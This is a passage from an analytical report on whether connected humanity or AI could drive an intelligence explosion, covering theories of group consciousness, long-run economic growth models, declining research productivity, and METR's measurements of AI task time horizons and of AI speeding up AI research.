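Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers connecting the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients after this operation by briefly showing them pictures to the left of where they were looking. The patients often said they had seen nothing, because the half of the brain that received the picture usually can't produce speech, yet they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. Researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one stream of consciousness or two. But in daily life they nearly always behave as one person, which suggests that one agent doesn't need a fully unified stream of thought.

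Two people's brains can also be connected from birth. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to the rest of the brain. When they were small, doctors covered Krista's eyes and flashed a light at Tatiana, and electrodes on Krista's scalp picked up a response from the visual part of her brain. Their family noticed that Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

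The ketchup story suggests the twins can share a taste but disagree about whether it is nice. They developed separate personalities even though their brains had been connected since before birth, when they had the best chance of growing into one system. Most of what we know about their shared experience comes from informal observation of this one pair, and their connection may be much weaker than a corpus callosum. Still, their case counts against the idea that any direct connection between brains would merge two people into one.

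### Could a country be conscious?

*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) argues that a conscious group may already exist. Materialists think people are conscious because of how the matter in their brains is organised. They generally accept that rabbits are conscious too, and that intelligent aliens could be, even with very different bodies.

Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and talk like people, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The aliens enjoy Shakespeare, though none of the insects know who he was. If the aliens behave as people do, it seems prejudiced to deny that they are conscious because their parts are separate animals. Rabbits are conscious without being as clever as people, so a rather stupid creature made of separate animals could be conscious too.

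The United States may be such an entity. Schwitzgebel estimates that a brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons. Each of about 300 million Americans has roughly 10^8 light-sensitive cells per eye, and even if only one three-hundredth of what these cells detect counts as communication between people, that also gives 10^14 connections. The country also uses its information. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its own members, and its diplomats announce its position to other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

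The comparison of connections is generous to the idea of a group mind. Schwitzgebel also calculates that a million people watching online video receive 10^12 bits per second. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, they would use only about 10 million of those bits, or one in 100,000. Schwitzgebel expects this objection and replies that little of the information neurons exchange gets much further processing either. He also accepts that exchanging a lot of information isn't enough for consciousness, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious.

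Other philosophers have looked for a feature of brains that countries lack. Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on large numbers of neurons firing in close synchrony, which may require millisecond precision. A signal in an optical cable takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world, so that precision would be very hard for a global brain to achieve. Schwitzgebel replies that an alien with very slow thoughts could be conscious if it behaved as people do, so synchrony may matter only for animals like us.

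Fred Dretske objected that a country's statements get their meaning only from conscious people, just as a column of mercury measures temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answered that the people who use a thermometer are outside it, while citizens are parts of their country.

David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, a more serious difficulty. The United States may owe most of its abilities to the intelligence of individual Americans and only a little to how they interact. If two people sat inside a mechanical mammoth and discussed how to steer it, there would be no need to suppose that the mammoth also had a mind. Schwitzgebel points out that parts of the human brain also do complicated work before passing on their results, and that 300 million people interact far more than two do. But those parts of the brain are far less capable than a whole person.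 Chalmers's suggestion fits the evidence about groups fairly well, since much of what groups achieve comes from letting clever individuals work and then sharing the results.

François Kammerer proposed a principle that would let materialists deny that the United States is conscious. In a reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel objects that the principle may not rule out consciousness in real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on internal details of its members, and that it looks ad hoc.

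### The exclusion rule

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory rules out conscious countries more directly. It links consciousness to Φ (phi), a measure of how much a system's causes and effects depend on the whole and can't be divided among its parts. Under the theory, when one system is inside another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, so a country can't be conscious if the people in it are.

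Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply this exclusion rule to two people talking. Conversation connects them, so the pair has some Φ, but much less than either brain. Under the rule, each person has an experience and the pair does not. Tononi and Koch conclude that the United States isn't conscious either. List tentatively argues from the same theory that group agents have no experiences.

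Schwitzgebel thinks the rule has stranger consequences than the ones it avoids. If a huge election with enough ballot questions made a country more integrated than a human brain, all the voters would lose consciousness. Because only the highest level of integration counts, a single extra ballot could be enough to cause this. The voters would still behave normally and say they felt fine.

The same would apply to linked brains. If engineers gradually strengthened the connection between two people, at some point a single new conscious subject would replace the two original ones. A global brain that became conscious in this way would end the separate consciousness of everyone whose brain was part of it. That would be much worse than the conformity Heylighen's critics feared.

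The rule may also be wrong. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* questions whether the rule follows from the theory's starting point, that each experience is definite and excludes others. Someone could accept that their own experience has clear borders without accepting that a larger system containing them has no experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues, against List, that a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though its experience would probably be very different from a person's.

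Neither side can test its answer on a country. People can report their experiences, but a country's spokespeople would say whatever the government had decided. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether his argument is a reason to believe that the United States is conscious or to distrust grand theories of consciousness. The argument also applies less clearly to connected humanity, which he suggests may not act as a unit the way the United States does.

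### What Vinge's claim needs

Vinge's argument doesn't require the system that "wakes up" to be conscious. A system with no consciousness or single stream of thought could still take over invention and design better successors. But to be an entity and not just a very productive society, it would need to be an agent, with judgements and aims that guide what it does. Agents without experiences can also "wake up" in a sense. List's example is a university that closes for the holidays, leaves automatic replies on its email and resumes work early when the press uncovers a scandal.

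Superhuman capability doesn't require even that much unity. Markets combine the knowledge of millions of people without forming aims, and Genewein and colleagues define ASI by its results, not by whether it is one mind. Acting as one agent helps when the parts of a project have to fit together. An airliner will not fly if its wing and engine designers rely on contradictory assumptions. But a scientific field can benefit when rival groups pursue contradictory theories until the evidence favours one.

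A single stream of thought could help with problems that require one mind to hold all the relevant facts at once, which groups are likely to fail at according to the better-minds view. Consciousness would not obviously help. If Schwitzgebel is right, the United States is already conscious, and this has not made it more intelligent. Consciousness would matter more for ethics, because a conscious network might be able to suffer, and switching it off could harm the network itself, apart from any harm to its members.

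## Is human progress speeding up?

The argument that connected humanity will become a superintelligence assumes that technology and connection speed each other up. If so, output and discovery should take less and less time to double as the population grows and becomes more connected. The doubling time for output clearly fell over the last few thousand years taken as a whole, but not over the last fifty.

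### Kurzweil's law

The best-known version of the claim is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil expects the pace of change to rise exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have counted each whole decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years.

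A rate that doubles every decade grows only exponentially, but Kurzweil also believes that the doubling times shrink. The computing speed that a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. That acceleration didn't last. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the computing speed per dollar of graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

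For technology in general, Kurzweil relies on a list of milestones. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web went from nothing to worldwide use within a decade.

Such a list favours the recent past, because people remember recent events better and split them into more separate entries. Suppose important inventions arrive at a steady rate, but the chance that one gets onto the list is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain as many inventions from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and progress will seem to accelerate towards the present. Someone who made a list in the same way in 1800 would have seen progress accelerating towards 1800. Kurzweil replied to his critics by plotting fifteen lists that other people had drawn up, which showed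 the same pattern. This weakens the charge that he picked convenient events, but the other lists could easily share the bias towards recent ones.

### How more people could speed up growth

Economists avoid lists of inventions by studying population and output. Many of their models use an equation like this one, where *A* is the level of technology and *S* is research effort, which can simply mean the number of researchers:

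d*A*/d*t* = *d* · *S*^*a* · *A*^*b*

The constant *d* sets the overall speed of research. The exponent *a* measures how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, *a* is lower. The exponent *b* measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If *b* is 1, a team of fixed size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 0, it adds the same amount every year, and if *b* is negative, the amount shrinks each year.

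Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *d* · *S*^*a* · *A*^(*b* − 1). Now suppose that better technology supports more people, and so more researchers, with *S* proportional to *A*^*m*. The growth rate is then proportional to

*A*^(*am* + *b* − 1)

If *am* + *b* is greater than 1, every improvement in technology raises the growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic.

In a farming society, *m* may be large. Land is limited, so each additional worker adds less food than the last, and the population grows until people are back at subsistence. If landowners receive one-third of output, the population that the land can support rises with the cube of technology, so *m* is 3 and doubling the level of technology lets the land support eight times as many people. If *a* is 1, growth accelerates as long as *b* is above −2, so it can speed up even as ideas get much harder to find.

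But if people have fewer children as they get richer, better technology no longer produces more researchers. The outcome then depends on how the number of researchers changes for other reasons, as the table shows for values of *b* below 1.

| Number of researchers | Growth of technology |
|---|---|
| Rises fast enough with technology | Keeps accelerating |
| Grows by a steady *n*% a year | Settles at *an*/(1 − *b*)% a year |
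| Stays the same | Slows towards zero, though technology still improves |
| Shrinks by a steady percentage | Stops at a ceiling |

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the same model can explain both why growth accelerated in the distant past and why it hasn't accelerated since 1880. Growth stopped accelerating because the link from output to population changed.

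### A million years of population

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) tested the simplest version of this model, in which *a* and *b* are both 1 and population is always as large as technology allows. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to its size. Kremer used estimates of world population for 37 periods starting in 1,000,000 BC. Each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The last column below applies the 0.52-point estimate to some of Kremer's data.

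| Date | Population (millions) | Growth in the following period (% a year) | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The fit is close from 1700 to 1900 and much rougher before that. The 92% figure also depends heavily on the twentieth century, when both population and growth were far higher than ever before. Random shocks average out over time, so it makes sense to give longer periods more weight. When Kremer did this, population accounted for only 62% of the variation.

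Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If people everywhere started with similar technology, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most densely populated, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is good evidence that population size matters, because the regions couldn't borrow one another's inventions. But there were very few regions, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

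As with von Foerster's curve, the pattern broke down in the 1960s. Under the pattern, today's population of more than eight billion should be growing by over 4% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%. Kremer doesn't regard this as a failure of the general theory. In a fuller version of the model, incomes eventually rise too fast for population to keep up, and richer parents choose to have fewer children.

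### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Because people in rich countries have fewer children, later researchers have mostly studied total output. Hanson, an economist, used estimates of world output going back two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He argued that output grew exponentially for long periods and occasionally switched to a much faster rate, rather than accelerating smoothly. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. In that model, industry would become dominant only in 2020.

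This model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But a model with several growth rates ought to fit better because it has more numbers to adjust, so its forecasts are a tougher test. If the next jump were as large as the earlier ones, output would start doubling every one to three weeks, and Hanson thought this might happen within a century. So far, the economy hasn't even reached the model's growth rate for industry, which doubles output every 6.3 years, or about 12% growth a year. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025.

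David Roodman took the opposite approach in the analysis Coefficient Giving published in 2020. He fitted one accelerating curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, he put output at $1.6 billion at the start of that period and nearly $74 trillion at the end. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions can have effects that last for centuries, so he added random shocks that feed into later growth. He then ran the model thousands of times to see what other histories it could produce. In some, growth exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000.

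Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories, a very good fit. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman takes this result as a sign that the economy is unstable, and doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He thinks the economy could explode, or could collapse if, for example, growth used up natural resources.

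The model also failed to predict some changes in growth. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high when Roodman fitted the model only to data from before each date, so the Industrial Revolution looks like a break with the past and not just good luck. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts, and the gap has become large. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power *B*, and output becomes infinite at date *T*, the growth rate at date *t* is 1/(*B*(*T* − *t*)). With Roodman's estimate of about 0.55 for *B* and a *T* of 2047, growth should have been about 6.5% in 2019 and more than 8% in 2025.

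### How reliable is the early history?

Fitting any curve to ten thousand years of data requires trust in the early figures. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel concludes that most of those figures deserve very little. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

The agreement among several datasets isn't independent confirmation, because they share sources. DeLong (1998) built a history of world output from Kremer's population figures, and Hanson relied on DeLong. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas of population history that Kremer used.

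Garfinkel found that the population estimates up to 1700, taken at face value, didn't clearly show acceleration. His range for *B* was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He thinks a single transition around the time of the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of steady acceleration.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 over the 10,000 years before AD 1. The usual estimates imply that it grew only about fortyfold in that time, so growth must have accelerated. But Christiano admits that this argument depends heavily on the population in AD 1, which nobody knows accurately. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100 over those 10,000 years,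 which is much more plausible.

Christiano still prefers a smooth curve with random shocks, because it is simpler and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answers that growth would have accelerated during those centuries under either theory. He also finds it easy to believe that industrial societies grow faster because they no longer depend on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, most of their people can read, and they fund scientific research. Christiano objects that the more causes there are, the more gradual the change should be, unless they all arrived together. Garfinkel thinks they arrived at roughly the same time, and mentions the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines profitable, and cheap coal powered them.

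A curve's close fit to past data can't settle whether human progress is speeding up. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) includes a simple hyperbola that accounts for 99.6% of the variation in world output from AD 1 to 1973 but also implies that output became infinite in 1987. The paper's preferred model of output is a different hyperbola, which fits even better.

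In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman responds that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, when any value above zero leads to a singularity. He accepts that growth may accelerate in bursts, but points out that this doesn't rule out an explosion, since each burst could be faster than the last.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for acceleration, which seems about right. The dispute matters here because the two accounts suggest different causes of growth. If growth accelerated smoothly with population, more minds probably produced more ideas. If it jumped once or twice, the cause may have been farming, coal or the scientific method, and there is less reason to expect another jump just because more people can talk to one another.

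### Fewer gains from each researcher

Records of the last century are far better, and they show that research has become less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020). They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so it also reflects spending on equipment.

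Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 41% growth a year. That rate has held steady, but the number of researchers rose eighteenfold between the early 1970s and 2014. Each researcher in 2014 was therefore contributing less than 6% as much as one in the early 1970s, which means research productivity had halved about every ten years.

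The same figures give an estimate of *b*. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 14% per doubling. If *a* is 1, that puts *b* at about 0.8. So ideas for improving chips became harder to find quite slowly, and the number of researchers grew so much because the industry needed so many of those ideas.

The American economy as a whole did much worse. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has roughly halved. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41. Their estimate corresponds to a *b* of about −2.1, just below the −2 that a farming society needs for growth to accelerate. Garfinkel warns that with modern data for a key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. But a figure from a rich country in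 the twentieth century may be a poor guide to how hard it was for farming societies to invent better tools.

One objection to these results is that they depend on measuring progress in percentages. A chip designer in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, even though it took a team 18 times larger to achieve the same percentage increase. The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that percentages are the wrong measure for productivity in general. He found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, has grown roughly linearly in many countries. The size of the yearly gain has changed only rarely, as it did around 1930 in the United States. The percentage growth rate therefore falls even while the yearly gain stays the same.

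Philippon's result makes the slowdown look less like a failure, because people are still gaining as much each year as before. But for the whole economy, progress per researcher has fallen in both percentage and absolute terms. If 23 times as many researchers add the same amount to American productivity each year, each one adds about a twenty-third as much.

Some of the missing progress may be in things that productivity statistics barely count, such as cleaner air and longer lives. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work more often as their numbers grow, which would mean that *a* is below 1 and that ideas haven't become as hard to find as they seem.

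### When there are fewer people

Rich countries have kept growing mainly by putting more of their people into research. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. American research effort grew 23-fold while the population grew less than threefold, and a country can't keep raising the share of its effort that goes into research.

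Other countries can still add many more researchers, but the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by Bloom's co-author Charles Jones, models what would happen if the population then shrank for a long time. Suppose there are ten million researchers and their number falls by 1% every year. All future research then adds up to about a billion researcher-years, as much as those ten million would do in a century. In Jones's model, knowledge levels off and living standards stop rising while the population dwindles.

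The global-brain story depends on technology continuing to bring more minds into the network, but beyond a certain level of wealth, technology seems to lead to fewer minds. Families might start having more children again, though, and the model doesn't include machines that do research.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Falling research productivity could mean that scientists are making smaller discoveries, or that discoveries of the same size take more work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure the discoveries themselves with the CD index, a score based on what later papers cite. Later papers should cite a paper together with its sources if it builds on older work, but without them if it replaces that work, because nobody needs the sources any more.

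Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *j* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and *k* the number that cite only its sources. The score is

(*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*)

If ten later papers cite only the new paper, five cite only its sources and five cite both, the score is 5/20, or 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1.

Park and colleagues calculated disruptiveness scores for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average paper's score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to almost zero in the physical sciences. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers each year hardly changed. If that is right, scientists are making important breaks with the past about as often as before, while publishing far more papers.

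Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that missing data caused the decline. If a database lists no sources for a paper, it can't count later papers as citing those sources, so *j* and *k* are zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has any citations. Older papers are much more likely to have their sources missing. When Holst and colleagues removed papers with no listed sources, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they adjust for missing sources.

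Longer reference lists also distort the score. A paper with fifty sources gives later authors many more chances to cite one of them than a paper with ten, which pushes its score towards zero even if it is just as original. These problems make the estimated size of the decline unreliable. The evidence that the same progress now takes more researchers is considerably stronger, because it doesn't depend on citation habits.

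### The internet decades

If connection speeds up progress, the effect should be visible by now, because no earlier technology connected so many people as quickly as the internet. The share of people using it rose from less than 1% in 1995 to about 75% in 2025.

World output doesn't show the expected acceleration. By Maddison's estimates, it tripled between 1950 and 1973, doubling about every 14 years. Between 1973 and 2000 it doubled about every 22 years. The next doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years, and much of that growth came from China and other poorer countries adopting existing technology.

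The United States is a better test of new ideas because it was already using much of the best technology available. The table gives approximate growth in American output per hour worked.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Americans online at the end | World population online at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8 | None | None |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5 | 9% | Under 1% |
| 1995–2004 | 3 | 65% | 14% |
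| 2005–2019 | 1.5 | 89% | 54% |

Productivity grew quickly while most Americans were getting online, but growth slowed again as billions of people elsewhere joined them. In 2025 productivity grew by 2% to 3%, which is good by recent standards but no better than in the 1950s and 1960s.

Official figures may miss much of what the internet provides. Wikipedia is free, so it adds almost nothing to measured output, though millions of people would pay for it if they had to. But the economist Chad Syverson calculated in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) that without the productivity slowdown after 2004, the American economy would have been producing around $3 trillion more a year, far more than most estimates of what free online services are worth. Productivity growth also slowed in many other countries, whether or not they used much digital technology.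 Free services probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

Studies of science show that connecting researchers helps in some ways and may do harm in others. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) studied Bitnet, an early network that linked American universities in the 1980s. Engineers at connected universities wrote more papers together, and researchers at middle-ranking universities gained the most because they could work with people at the top ones. So a network can make better use of existing talent.

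In the same year, the sociologist James Evans, who later co-wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, found that as journals went online, authors cited newer papers and fewer different ones. Search engines and links make it easy to find what everyone else is reading. Other researchers found that citations had become less concentrated over the twentieth century, so it isn't clear that science as a whole narrowed.

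AI tools also seem to have opposing effects. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. More productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference in output. Tripling the number of papers also wouldn't triple knowledge, especially if more of them covered the same topics.

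Defenders of the global brain can fairly reply that nobody knows what would have happened without the internet. Ideas may have been getting harder to find so quickly that research would have slowed much more if scientists still had to wait for journals to arrive by post. In that case the internet would be very valuable, but it would only be keeping progress steady, and an explosion requires much more than steady progress.

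The growth equation suggests why even a large boost to growth might not last. If the internet raises *d* by making every researcher 50% more productive, technology grows 50% faster at first. But as technology advances, new ideas become harder to find, and growth falls back to *an*/(1 − *b*), which doesn't depend on *d*. Technology stays permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but it grows no faster than before. The American record roughly fits this pattern, since growth surged as people got online and then returned to its old rate.

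Connection could speed up progress indefinitely only if it kept making researchers more productive, by larger and larger amounts, or kept adding new ones. The internet has already reached most people, so it can't bring in many billions more. AI might restore the link between progress and the number of researchers, because a richer society can build more computers even if its people have fewer children.

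## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

AI could restore the link between technology and the number of researchers only if AI systems can do much of the research themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published the most detailed evidence on whether they can. By its measurements, AI is improving extremely fast, and AI itself is probably one of the reasons. But most of the tasks METR uses have answers that are easy to check.

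### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. A typical curve of this kind is

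*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one-half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

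In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means growth had risen from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

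Much of this change came well before November. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had already cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), partly because newer models had kept to a faster trend that began in 2024. A fall from 4 months to 3.6 is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. So the time horizon clearly began growing faster around 2024, but there is only weak evidence that its doubling time is still shrinking, as an explosion requires.

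### What the time horizon leaves out

METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work at any job. METR's test tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score them. They also take a newcomer longer than someone who already knows the project. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially.

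Long time horizons are also hard to measure, because an agent that succeeds at nearly every task leaves few failures to fit a curve to. METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its older tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes a model whose time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress.

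The November update added longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But research directions are hard to score, so these failures matter more for AI research than another coding success would.

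The Epoch Capabilities Index, an independent measure, combines scores from many tests into one scale. Among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by rewarding answers that a program has checked. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, but had too little early data to rule it out.

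Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection, similar to Chalmers's point about measures of intelligence. A claim about acceleration needs a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius for temperature, and no measure of AI ability has them. The time horizon partly avoids this problem because hours are equal units of time, but nobody knows whether going from 10 hours to 20 is as large a gain in ability as going from one hour to two.

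### Money, chips and algorithms

AI can improve because companies spend more on computing, the same money buys faster chips, or better algorithms need less computing for the same result. Genewein and colleagues multiplied these three factors and rounded down to get their figure of tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Since the factors multiply, the last column below gives each one's share of the growth, calculated with logarithms.

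| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips for the same money | 1.5-fold | 17% |
| More spending | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| More efficient algorithms | 3-fold | 45% |
| All three (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) | 11.25-fold | 100% |

The figure for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where researchers each year needed only about a third as much computing as the year before to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012. More recent estimates for AI in general are closer to sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold.

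Steady tenfold growth doesn't explain an acceleration, so at least one factor has to grow faster than before. Spending is an obvious candidate because companies can use higher revenue to buy more computers. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

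Todd points out that this may not mean any company's growth has sped up. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company has accelerated. Progress measured by the best AI models could speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

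### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems do AI research well, they should mainly speed up progress in algorithms. For 11 weeks ending in late October 2026, Anthropic let METR look for such an effect in its internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

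One of its main pieces of evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, and no faster trend.

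METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

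The acceleration may have other explanations. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic improved quickly partly because it was catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, because money also pays for experiments, data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

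Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). Even if the employees were right, bottlenecks could keep the company's overall gain much smaller. If AI makes 45% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.55 + 0.45/12, or about 59%, of its former time, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

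### Conflicting testimony

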